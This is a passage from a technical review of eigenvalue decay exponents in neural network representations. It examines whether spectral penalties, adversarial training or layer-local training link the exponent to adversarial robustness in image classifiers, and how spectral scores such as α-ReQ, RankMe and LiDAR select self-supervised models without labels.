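
The shallow networks are the best place to look for an explanation, since both have 2,000 hidden units and classify MNIST. Nassar and colleagues gained robustness by raising the effective dimensionality, and Gerum and colleagues by lowering it. The most visible difference between the networks is the activation function, but it can't account for the conflict by itself. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh:

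sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ · tanh(z/2).

We can therefore turn any sigmoid network into a tanh network that computes the same function by halving the weights into and out of the hidden layer and adjusting the output biases. The two networks also have the same spectral exponent, because centring the activations removes the shift between them, and the factor of ½ makes each sigmoid eigenvalue a quarter of the corresponding tanh eigenvalue. Batch normalization doesn't change this, because in a trained network it is a fixed rescaling that the weights can absorb. The activation function can still affect the result of training, because the two networks start as different functions and may end as different ones.

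The exponents of the unpenalized networks could better explain why the two studies differ. If robustness peaks at α = 2.5 and falls on both sides, a network that starts at 1.3 gains from a steeper spectrum, and one that starts at 6 could gain from a flatter one, even if the penalty takes it past the peak to 1. Nassar and colleagues plot the spectrum of their unpenalized network, which decays faster than 1/n, but don't fit an exponent to it. That exponent would have to be well above the peak for a single curve to explain both studies. Even then, α = 1 would not be the best choice, and their experiment doesn't suggest that it is, since they compared it only with no penalty.

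Penalty strength is another candidate, with some direct evidence behind it. In Gerum and colleagues' shallow network, the strong penalty generally gave more robustness than the weak one, so the exponent isn't the only thing that matters. The strong penalty can also outweigh the classification loss. When a network's exponent is 2 away from its target, the strong penalty adds 2.0 to the loss and the weak one adds 0.2, while the classification loss for ten classes starts at about 2.3 if the network guesses evenly. Nassar and colleagues' penalty is similar in size, adding nearly β for a network with a very steep spectrum, where β is between 1 and 5. A penalty that large could make a network more robust simply by interfering with how closely it fits the training images.

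In the contrastive model of Kostousov and colleagues, the fit to brain recordings also varied with the strength of the penalty, even among networks with similar exponents. A good control would apply a strong penalty with the ordinary network's exponent as its target, as Gerum and colleagues did with a weak penalty. Any gain in robustness would then be due to the penalty and not to a change in α.

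*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) reports a later result consistent with the findings of Gerum and colleagues. It compares standard end-to-end training with a method that trains each layer on its own local objective. Both produce broken power-law spectra, but the locally trained networks have faster tail decay and are more robust. The paper attributes the weaker robustness of end-to-end training to its slower tail decay. The comparison does not establish this, because the training methods differ in much more than the spectrum.

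### Attacks that may be too weak

Both studies could also have overestimated robustness, by different amounts for different networks. If their code follows the printed PGD formula, which uses raw gradients, then in 40 steps with η = 0.01 a pixel can reach the limit of ε = 0.05 only if its gradient averages at least 0.125, or 0.25 for ε = 0.1. The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. All else equal, an image classified with 99% confidence has a tenth of the gradient of one classified with 90%, so the attack's first steps are about a tenth as large. The standard attack uses only the sign of the gradient and could reach either limit within ten steps.

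This matters because the penalties may change the size of the gradients. In Gerum and colleagues' convolutional network on MNIST, the strong penalty improved accuracy under PGD but not under FGSM, even though a properly working PGD attack should be the harder test. We would expect this result if the penalty shrank the gradients, since that would weaken PGD but not FGSM, which ignores their size. The FGSM and PGD results agreed much better in the dense networks, so the finding that higher exponents help there is more reliable.

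Gerum and colleagues also used modest attack strengths of 0.05 to 0.1 on MNIST, where the usual limit is 0.3, and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where it is 8/255 (about 0.03). These settings are reasonable for comparing weak networks with one another, but results at these strengths don't show that a spectral penalty would be much use as a defence.

Researchers have known for years that many proposed defences relied on gradient masking and failed against stronger attacks, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. The standard test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning and includes one that uses no gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that on MNIST, AutoAttack was stronger than 50 runs of PGD with 500 steps each. Those runs total 25,000 steps per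 image, compared with 40 in the spectral experiments.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either study with AutoAttack, or an ImageNet-scale test of whether a target exponent improves robustness. Kostousov and colleagues did apply Gerum and colleagues' penalty to a ResNet-50 trained on a subset of ImageNet, but they measured how well the network fit brain recordings, not its robustness. The missing MNIST experiment would take little compute. Both groups released their code, so someone could train the same network with each penalty, using the same range of targets, and attack the trained networks with AutoAttack.

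### Changing the spectrum after training

A training penalty changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and it can change everything else in the network. Changing the spectrum after training avoids most of these side effects. The simplest way is to multiply the activation along the nth eigenvector by √(c·n^(−α)/λ_n), which gives the layer any chosen exponent α without changing the eigenvectors.

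He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, use the exponent to describe where features fall between whitened and collapsed. Whitened features have an exponent of 0 and equal variance in every direction, while collapsed features have very fast decay and hardly distinguish one image from another. Their method, PostMan-Pat, enforces a chosen exponent on a pretrained encoder. They report better transfer to new tasks and better label efficiency (accuracy with few labelled examples) across several self-supervised methods and architectures. The degree of whitening mattered most when labels were scarce.

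Rescaling each direction by a nonzero factor loses no information, so a linear probe with plenty of labels and unlimited training can undo it. When labels are scarce, the probe learns mainly along the high-variance directions, and rescaling changes how much it learns along the others. As in the learning curves of the previous section, slower decay helps if the target lies far down the spectrum and hurts if it lies along the first few eigenvectors. The best exponent for post-processing therefore depends on the task, and a gain in label efficiency is not evidence of greater robustness.

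Other methods reshape the spectrum during self-supervised training without a penalty on the exponent. *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) generalizes whitening by applying an arbitrary function to the eigenvalues of the embeddings, the network's output vectors, before computing the loss. The function determines the spectrum towards which training pushes the embeddings. Whitening corresponds to one of many functions that might prevent collapse.

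### Flat targets at ImageNet scale

Most spectral penalties now used on large datasets push towards a flat spectrum. They are meant to prevent collapse in self-supervised learning, not to improve adversarial robustness. *LeJEPA* (2025) trains a network to predict the embedding of one view of an image from that of another. It also pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction and so an exponent of 0. The paper argues that this distribution minimizes the prediction risk across a broad family of later tasks.

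*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also aims for equal eigenvalues, but it constrains only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, not the rest of their distribution. One term limits the total variance, and another, based on the logarithm of the covariance determinant, penalizes small eigenvalues. The two terms balance at the same value for every eigenvalue, so the regularizer alone is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, though the main training loss can still make them unequal.

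In practice, LeJEPA's embeddings do not become isotropic. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the embeddings' participation ratio stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout training. LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian. Embeddings can pass this test without using every dimension. When Das and Chaudhari optimized batches of 256 embeddings to pass it, every batch using only 48 of the 64 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those using only 32.

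Checking more directions doesn't help, because the differences between directions are too small compared with the sampling noise. If the embeddings spread evenly over r of d dimensions, the variance of their projections differs between random directions, and these differences have variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For 48 of 64 dimensions, that is 0.010. In an isotropic batch of B embeddings, sampling noise alone produces a variance of about 2/B, or 0.008 for 256 embeddings, which is nearly as large. With 1,024 embeddings, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test correctly rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

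Das and Chaudhari then enforced the Gaussian target more strictly, which raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 78.9% to 80.0%. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when they stopped requiring an embedding's length to be independent of its direction, as it is in the Gaussian. They argue that ambiguous images should have shorter embeddings, because the embeddings of different views of such an image vary more in direction. Their final regularizer, PolarReg, beat earlier LeJEPA variants by 1.8 points on ImageNet-1k and matched their accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs.

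They also point out that the argument for isotropic embeddings concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and that the structure of real tasks can favour unequal variances. However, PolarReg still pushes the directions of the embeddings to be uniform, so its success doesn't show that a power law would work better than a flat target.

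## Spectral exponents of adversarially robust networks

Researchers can use spectral penalties to change α and test whether robustness follows. They can also measure the spectra of networks already made robust by adversarial training or a similar method. This second approach needs no spectral penalty, and it works at ImageNet scale because robust ImageNet classifiers are publicly available. Robust networks have slightly faster eigenvalue decay than standard networks of the same architecture. But α is a poor predictor of which of two different architectures is more robust, and there is little evidence that faster decay causes the robustness.

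### Matched pairs of networks

Kong and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. The attacks used to train the robust ResNet-50 could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3. The attacks used for the ResNet-18 were much weaker. They could change each pixel value by up to 0.5/255, which is a Euclidean distance of at most 0.76 over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. In both pairs, the robust network had slightly larger exponents across its layers, but they stayed well below 1. The exponent was at least 1 in a recording of 166 neurons from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, although the researchers warned that so few neurons may not give a stable value.

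With only 2,816 images for layers with hundreds of thousands of units, the measured slope can be too shallow, so the difference within each pair is more reliable than the exponents themselves. But when Kong and colleagues drew 166 random units from the layer of each network that best predicted the macaque responses, the exponents were still below the macaque value. The shortage of images therefore can't fully explain the gap between networks and cortex.

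The rise in α matters much more as evidence than whether it ended above or below 1. Kong and colleagues consider exponents below 1 consistent with the smoothness theorem because attacks can still fool the robust networks. But attacks can fool almost any network, since no known training method removes adversarial examples completely. The theorem also sets no threshold for a finite layer.

The networks in each pair share an architecture and a dataset, so adversarial training probably caused the larger exponent. This doesn't show that a larger exponent would make a network robust, because adversarial training changes much besides the eigenvalues.

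### Forty networks

Kong and colleagues then widened the comparison to 26 standard networks and 14 robust ones. Most of the robust networks came from adversarial training, and the others from three related methods, one of which penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The researchers measured robustness as accuracy on ImageNet validation images after 20 steps of PGD, averaged over three ways of limiting the perturbation. They kept the limits small because stronger attacks would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy. One limit allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/1020, which is a quarter of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale and 1/32 of the 8/255 limit common on CIFAR-10.

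They again took each network's exponent from the layer that best predicted macaque V1 responses. They first identified this layer with partial least squares, a regression on a small number of combined features, then repeated the analysis with ridge regression, which keeps all the features but penalizes large weights. The table gives the correlations across the 40 networks. The frequency score measures how closely a network's preferred spatial frequencies match those of macaque V1 cells.

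| Correlation between | Partial least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy and neural predictivity | 0.772 | 0.696 |
| Adversarial accuracy and α | 0.362 (p = 0.022) | 0.159 (p = 0.327) |
| Adversarial accuracy and frequency score | 0.544 | 0.624 |
| Neural predictivity and frequency score | 0.663 | 0.565 |

The correlation with α is the only one of the four that loses statistical significance when the regression method changes. Even the larger of the two estimates means that α accounts for only 13% of the variance in adversarial accuracy. If we treat the 40 networks as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap substantially, running from about 0.06 to 0.61 and from about −0.16 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a moderate one.

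In networks with the same architecture, though, the robust version generally had the higher exponent under either regression. A consistent rise within pairs can nearly disappear in the full collection if α varies enough between architectures. Suppose adversarial training raises α by exactly 0.1 in every architecture, and adversarial accuracy depends only on whether a network had that training. Across 26 standard and 14 robust networks, the correlation between α and adversarial accuracy is then about 0.36 if the standard deviation of α between architectures is 0.125, and about 0.16 if it is 0.3. These correlations are almost exactly the two measured values.

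Architectures can easily differ by this much, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Paquette and colleagues did without any adversarial training. Using the layer that best predicts V1 adds variation, because its depth can differ between networks and α changes with depth. We can therefore infer little about a network's robustness from its exponent without comparing it with that of a standard network of the same architecture.

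The much stronger correlation between adversarial accuracy and neural predictivity (0.772) also calls for some caution. Robust networks had both higher adversarial accuracy and better predictions of V1, so the difference between robust and non-robust networks could produce much of the correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each group. The relationship also levels off. When Kong and colleagues varied the Euclidean limit on perturbations in adversarial training, neural predictivity rose until the limit reached 0.5 and then stayed flat.

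A network can also become a better model of V1 without any change in its eigenvalues. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, write the error of a regression from network activations to neural responses as

E = Σ W_i E_i,

where W_i is the share of the neural response variance along the network's ith eigenvector, and E_i depends only on the eigenvalues and the number of training images. This is the same kind of learning curve as in the theory of linear readouts, with recorded neurons as the target. The formula lets them combine the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment W_i of another and calculate the resulting error. They conclude that adversarial training improves the alignment between a network's eigenvectors and activity in early visual cortex. If so, neural predictivity can rise with robustness even when α barely moves.

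### Less variance at high spatial frequencies

Kong and colleagues propose that α rises because less of a robust network's variance comes from fine image detail. In the mouse recordings, the first principal components reflected coarse image features and later ones finer features. Slow decay would then mean that many units respond strongly to fine detail, which an attacker can change without people noticing.

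To test this, they showed each network 1,000 Gabor patches, small striped patterns that fade towards the edges. The patches combined ten orientations, ten phases and ten spatial frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image. For the central unit of each feature map, they averaged the responses over orientation and phase and recorded the frequency with the highest average. They then repeatedly sampled 150 such units and compared the distribution of preferred frequencies with published measurements from macaque V1. The frequency score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so a score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

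Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The gain was larger in ResNet-50, which had the stronger adversarial training, as we would expect if the training caused the gain, but two networks are too few to establish a dose-response relationship. Many units preferred the highest frequencies even in the robust networks, compared with only 4 of the 101 macaque cells.

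The correlation of 0.544 between frequency score and adversarial accuracy supports the first half of the explanation, that robust networks have less extreme frequency preferences. The second half, that these preferences determine α, has less support because the published correlations link the frequency score to robustness and neural predictivity, but not to α. A unit's preferred frequency also doesn't show how much its response varies across natural images. The score measures how similar a network's preferred frequencies are to those of macaques, so a network could score low because its frequencies were lower.

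The closest thing to a direct test comes from Kong and colleagues, who raised the resolution of greyscale photographs from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80 pixels and found that α fell in both the standard and the robust ResNets. Finer detail in the input seems to flatten a layer's spectrum. But robustness involves more than ignoring fine detail. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise and more sensitive to noise at low and middle frequencies.

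### Networks trained one layer at a time

Two studies look for the same relationship in networks without adversarial training. Both train each hidden layer on its own error signal, which is more biologically plausible than sending one error back through the whole network. Jiang and colleagues trained networks with eight layers of 200 units on MNIST and fitted the exponent to the first ten eigenvalues. The exponent rose with depth, from below 1 in the first layer to above 1 in the deeper layers, which also lost less accuracy under attack.

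They added each perturbation to the input of the layer under test, not to the image. They used the same range of strengths for every layer, so the comparison depends partly on the scale of the activations. A perturbation of 0.5 per unit matters much less if typical activations are 10 than if they are 1. Scale has no effect on α, so a deeper layer could look more robust because its activations are larger, whatever the shape of its spectrum.

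Jiang and colleagues also measured α on the perturbed activations. As Gaussian noise grew stronger, accuracy and α fell together, and their relationship in the first three layers was almost perfectly linear (R² above 0.99). This fit is little evidence about robustness, because any two quantities that fall steadily as noise increases will correlate. White noise adds equal variance in every direction of a layer's input, so it should flatten the spectrum whatever happens to accuracy. Under FGSM, which doesn't perturb all directions equally, the relationship between α and accuracy wasn't even monotonic.

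Because of the drop after the tenth eigenvalue, Jiang and colleagues had to treat the layers as having 30 to 35 units instead of 200 to predict the participation ratio from the exponent.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, first posted in September 2025, includes the tail that this fit leaves out. Its networks have three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units and learn MNIST or greyscale CIFAR-10. The loss for each layer adds a classification term to

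|d_F / d_B − r|,

where d_F is the total squared distance between activations for images of different classes, d_B is the same total for images of the same class, and r is a target ratio. Training therefore controls directly how far apart the classes are compared with the spread within each one.

In the end-to-end networks, the exponent of the first part of the broken power law increased from layer to layer, but the paper attributes their weaker robustness to the slower decay of the tail. The distances between classes are at least as good an explanation. If activations for different classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class, an attacker has to move an activation farther to change the prediction, however the tail decays. The attack was FGSM, so the robustness advantage may not hold against a stronger attack.

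The two-part shape also depends on the images. It persisted in wider networks but changed when the researchers destroyed the images' spatial structure while keeping their statistics the same.

### Do robust networks use fewer dimensions?

A larger α means fewer effective dimensions, so other measures of rank should also be lower in robust networks if the matched-pair result holds generally. Most published measurements are consistent with this, but few are of activation covariance.

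Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, cite earlier findings that adversarial training lowers the rank of both weight matrices and representations, and that penalties favouring low rank can improve adversarial robustness. In their own experiments, they varied class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. More selective networks had fewer dimensions in their early layers and withstood adversarial attacks better, but did worse on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur. Training a ResNet-18 towards lower selectivity raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%. Since the researchers manipulated selectivity and not dimensionality, either could be responsible for these differences in robustness.

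Some of the agreement comes from measures that share a name but are computed on different objects, such as weights and activations. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reviews evidence that adversarial training makes weight matrices sparser and lowers their effective rank, but describes the general relationship between effective rank and robustness as dependent on context. Low-rank weights don't by themselves determine the spectrum of the activations.

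Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, report that "effective dimensionality" falls as robustness rises. They compute it as Σ λ_i/(λ_i + z), where the λ_i are eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and z is a constant. This counts the directions in which changing the weights would noticeably change the loss. In three networks, adversarial weight perturbation lowered the count by 19% to 24% on average, and by 29% to 31% with extra training data. This method trains against harmful changes to the weights as well as to the images, so it should flatten the loss and shrink the Hessian's eigenvalues almost by design. We can therefore learn very little about the activations from this result. Khachaturov and Mullins also say that their results don't establish causation.

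In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the confidence reached 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples had a participation ratio in image space of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, this ratio fell as robustness to AutoAttack rose, down to about 250 for the most robust networks. Real photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10.

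They argue that high dimensionality causes adversarial examples. If a class fills almost every direction of image space, any image is close to some image that the network assigns to that class. In their toy model of an ellipsoid in D-dimensional space, each direction the ellipsoid doesn't occupy adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. The ellipsoid is therefore close to most points only if it is nearly full-dimensional.

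The sampling method could produce much of this correlation by itself. Random noise has almost the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. A standard network reaches 90% confidence after tiny changes, which leaves the samples nearly as high-dimensional as the noise. A robust network needs larger changes, which reshape the samples more. Salvatore and colleagues report distances that shrink towards zero as the dimension rises, which fits this account. The fixed threshold is also stricter for robust networks. They typically classify real test images with only 60% to 70% confidence, so a sample at 90% has to be more typical of its class than most real images are. The experiment shows that robust networks are harder to fool starting from noise, but it is weaker evidence that dimension is the cause.

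Even within activation space, the effect of adversarial training on dimensionality can depend on how the input is changed. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) examines how a layer responds to small changes around a single image. It measures the dimensionality of these responses by their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In ResNet-50 networks, stronger adversarial training slightly lowered the stable rank for changes that resemble ordinary image augmentations, but generally raised it for random noise.

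There is little evidence on transformers. Salvatore and colleagues tested the standard CLIP image encoder, a vision transformer, and its samples also filled almost all of image space, but there was no adversarially trained version for comparison. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite relationship. When a network represents more features than it has directions, the features overlap, and an attacker can use one to disturb another. Having fewer effective dimensions should increase this interference. In a vision transformer with 384-dimensional embeddings, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the effective dimension, and the predicted interference appeared. This result concerns the pattern of the attacks, not accuracy under them, and the network had no adversarial training. Still, it suggests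 that how a network loses dimensions matters as much as how many it loses. No published study appears to have compared α in matched standard and robust transformers.

### The exponent as cause or by-product

A hidden layer's exponent can't determine robustness by itself, because the same function can be computed with almost any exponent at that layer. In a standard ResNet-50, for example, we can insert a linear map after one layer that rescales the activations along each eigenvector until α = 1, then multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of that map. The layer now has the ideal exponent, but the network is no more robust, because its predictions are unchanged on both clean and attacked images. If a larger α does help, it must be through other changes that training makes to the network at the same time.

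*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses attacks on linear classifiers when the inputs' covariance eigenvalues fall as i^(−β) and the total variance is held fixed. The true label depends only on the first eigenvector, but the learned classifier mistakenly puts some weight on other directions too. A larger β makes attacks less likely to succeed, whichever directions those are. For a given β, however, a classifier is more vulnerable if its misplaced weight lies in the tail than if it lies along the next few leading eigenvectors.

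Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another. If the network gives both directions equal weight, a perturbation of a given size changes the output by the same amount along either. But relative to how much clean inputs vary, that perturbation is ten times larger along the second. Adversarial training could reduce vulnerability by removing weight from low-variance input directions. If these directions contain mostly fine detail, the variance of fine features in later layers would probably fall too, and α would rise as a side effect.

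One experiment could help determine whether the rise in α contributes to robustness or is a by-product of adversarial training. Researchers could train two networks adversarially, adding to one a penalty that holds α at the value of the matching standard network. The penalty of Gerum and colleagues could do this, at least in small networks. If the penalized network were just as robust as the other under AutoAttack, the usual rise in α would be a by-product. A loss of robustness would be harder to interpret, since the penalty might interfere with adversarial training in other ways.

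## Predicting accuracy from the spectrum without labels

Researchers have also used eigenvalue decay exponents to predict how accurate a network will be on new tasks, although comparing exponents across architectures reveals little about robustness. Such predictions are needed in self-supervised learning, where a team may train dozens of networks on unlabelled images, with different learning rates and loss weights, and then have to choose one. The training loss doesn't help much because networks with similar losses can differ a lot in quality. Teams usually compare the networks by training a linear probe on each, but this requires labelled data, and the best network for one task may not be the best for another.

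Computing the eigenspectrum takes only one pass over unlabelled images, so if it reliably predicted probe accuracy, nobody would need labels to choose a network. The evidence that it does looked promising in 2022 but is much weaker now that researchers have tested more kinds of network.

### Accuracy and α across layers

In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues tested whether layers with α close to 1 support more accurate probes. They used three VGGs (plain convolutional networks), three ResNets and three vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. They also compared ResNet-50s trained either with labels or with one of three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins). At several depths in each network, they fitted α and trained a linear probe on STL-10 (ten kinds of object) or MIT67 (67 kinds of indoor scene).

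Across the nine networks, STL-10 accuracy correlated with α at −0.922 for layers with α above 1 and at 0.493 for layers with α below 1, so accuracy tended to rise as α approached 1 from either side. The paper's main text gives −0.922 for both groups, while the figure caption gives 0.493 for the second; only the latter fits the paper's conclusion. On MIT67 the correlations were −0.667 and 0.708 respectively, with the supervised ResNets as outliers.

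These correlations compare layers, many of them from the same network. Deeper layers were more accurate and also had exponents (α) closer to 1, so depth alone could produce the correlations. Someone choosing between networks would normally compare their last layers, where α was close to 1 in every network.

The optimum at 1 also depends on combining two kinds of network. Most intermediate layers of the convolutional networks had α below 1, and most transformer layers had α above 1, so accuracy rose with α in the convolutional networks and fell with α in the transformers. In the transformers, Ghosh and colleagues measured only the class token, a vector the network uses to summarize the image. This vector starts out identical for every image and gathers information from the image layer by layer. We expect it to vary along few directions in early layers, which would give a steep spectrum whether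 or not 1 is a special value.

Ghosh and colleagues say the relationship holds "under mild conditions", which a footnote explains as the representation containing information relevant to the task. They use this condition to explain why the correlation was weaker in the earliest layers and why the supervised ResNets did not follow the relationship on scenes. But checking for relevant information is the purpose of a linear probe, which requires labels, so a user without labels can't tell whether the condition holds.

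They also tested robustness to wrong labels. They froze the first part of a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the rest on STL-10, with correct labels or with 15% label noise. The noise lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 88.5% for Barlow Twins, from 88.8% to 85.6% for SimCLR, and from 88.4% to 81.2% for the supervised network. The self-supervised networks lost less accuracy and had exponents α closer to 1, but with only three networks, many other differences between them could also explain the result. During fine-tuning, α approached 1 as accuracy rose, but this doesn't always happen. In *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, fine-tuning improved a Barlow Twins network's accuracy but broke its power law.

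### Selecting training runs with α-ReQ

The same four researchers developed this idea into a selection method, α-ReQ. Agrawal and colleagues don't fix the target at 1. Their algorithm finds a suitable range of α during a hyperparameter search:

1. Train a batch of networks with different hyperparameters and compute α for each.
2. Discard the networks whose α is outside the current range.
3. Train linear probes on the remaining networks.
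4. Use the probe accuracies to update the range, then train the next batch.

Computing α requires no labels, but the algorithm still needs them to train probes in every round, and using α only reduces the number of probes. On one A100 GPU, computing α for ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for a probe, and the saving was similar on smaller datasets. This is useful, though training the network usually takes much longer than either.

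Agrawal and colleagues tested α on ResNet-50s trained with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They varied the learning rate, the weight of the loss term that decorrelates the outputs, and the width of the projector, a small network added on top of the main one during training. In their plots, α distinguished accurate networks from inaccurate ones much better than the training loss did. They report similar results for SimCLR.

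This sweep suits α particularly well because the decorrelation term acts directly on the spectrum. A large enough weight on this term pushes the outputs towards equal variances, and so towards α = 0, while too small a weight risks collapse and a large α. Both extremes can hurt accuracy, so a middle value of α should work best. A learning rate that is too low could hurt accuracy without affecting the spectrum so directly.

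Agrawal and colleagues describe a suitable α as necessary but not sufficient, and explain why with a thought experiment. If we swap activation vectors between images at random, so that a photograph of a cat gets the vector of a truck, the cloud of points doesn't change, and neither does α. But the vectors are then unrelated to the labels, so a linear probe fails on new images. The same argument applies to the participation ratio, effective rank and any other score computed only from the cloud.

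A suitable α isn't strictly necessary either. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that a linear map can change the covariance spectrum arbitrarily. If the map is invertible, a probe with enough data and training can undo it, as with He and Ozay's rescaling.

### Selecting by effective rank

Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe, the entropy-based effective rank, from the singular values of the projector's outputs (embeddings) over 25,600 images. RankMe does not require the spectrum to follow a power law. After training, users discard the projector and apply probes to the output of the main network, the encoder.

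The argument for RankMe is that a linear probe's predictions, apart from a constant offset, can't have a higher rank than the embeddings it takes as input. Higher rank therefore raises the maximum training accuracy, but only until the rank exceeds the number of classes. With ten classes, this argument gives no reason to prefer a rank of 1,000 to a rank of 500. It also covers only training accuracy on embeddings, so Garrido and colleagues had to check by experiment that higher rank also goes with higher accuracy on new data and on the encoder's outputs.

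Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50s with five self-supervised methods and evaluated them on 11 datasets. Within each method, networks with higher rank, as measured by RankMe, were usually more accurate, though on a dataset of car models the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank. They warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because rank isn't the only thing that affects accuracy.

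The table gives their selection results for three of the methods. SimCLR pulls together the embeddings of two versions of an image and pushes apart those of different images. VICReg matches the two versions while keeping the variance of each output high and the covariances between outputs low. DINO trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. For each row, the researchers varied one hyperparameter and chose the network with the highest accuracy on labelled ImageNet images, the highest RankMe, or the α closest to 1.

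| Method and hyperparameter | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
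| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

On average, networks chosen by RankMe score 0.4 percentage points lower on ImageNet than those chosen with labels, and networks chosen by α score 6.5 points lower. The 32.3% looks like an error or a failed probe, because the same network came within two points of the label-selected one on each of the ten other datasets. Without that row, the average gap for α is 2.8 points. Most of this gap comes from three rows, and in the remaining five, α does about as well as RankMe.

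The gap was also large when Garrido and colleagues pretrained on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs. When they used RankMe to choose VICReg's covariance weight, the resulting network had 36.9% accuracy, close to the best, compared with 25.4% when they used α. Neither score was clearly better when they fine-tuned the selected networks instead of training probes on them.

They also plotted accuracy against α for networks from four methods and found no clear link. When α was measured on embeddings, accuracy even tended to improve as α fell below 1. The power law fitted well only when the outputs had not collapsed. A collapsed spectrum has a plateau of large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop, so the slope of a single straight line doesn't describe either part.

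### Separating useful directions from noise

A high effective rank means that the activations vary in many directions, but that variation may come from noise or details irrelevant to the task. Self-supervised methods can encourage such variation because their losses often include a term that prevents collapse, and a network can reduce that term by spreading out any information it has.

LiDAR, the score proposed by Thilak and colleagues, tries to count only directions that separate one image from another. It treats each image as its own class and the transformed versions of that image as the members of the class. Let μ_x be the mean embedding of the versions of image x, and μ the mean over all images. Then

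Σ_b = E[(μ_x − μ)(μ_x − μ)ᵀ]

is the covariance between images. Σ_w is the average covariance of an image's versions around their own mean, plus a small constant on the diagonal that makes the matrix invertible. LiDAR is the entropy-based effective rank of the eigenvalues of

Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

These eigenvalues are large in directions where images differ much more from each other than versions of the same image do. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 directions, each with a total variance of 1.1. In 100 of them, the variance is 1.0 between images and 0.1 between versions of the same image. In the other 900, these variances are 0.01 and 1.09. The covariance of all the versions has equal eigenvalues, so its effective rank is 1,000, but LiDAR is about 107.

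LiDAR also solves the problem with linear maps, because an invertible linear map transforms both covariance matrices in the same way and so leaves LiDAR unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant. But LiDAR doesn't measure whether a difference between images matters for the task. If every photograph has a background that the transformations leave recognizable, directions that encode the background count fully, even if the labels depend only on the object in front.

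Thilak and colleagues compared LiDAR with RankMe on several methods, including data2vec and the joint-embedding predictive network I-JEPA. Both learn by predicting hidden parts of their input; I-JEPA predicts representations of hidden image regions. In the next table, τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the score and ImageNet probe accuracy. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means the score orders 75% of pairs of networks correctly. The percentages are the accuracies of the selected networks. RankMe appears twice because Thilak and colleagues found that it often worked better when computed on transformed images.

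| Runs | Best accuracy | RankMe | RankMe, transformed images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 70.6% | τ = 0.58, 56.8% | τ = 0.75, 67.9% | τ = 0.82, 67.9% |
| I-JEPA, random search | 69.0% | τ = 0.83, 53.4% | τ = 0.90, 53.4% | τ = 0.84, 61.2% |
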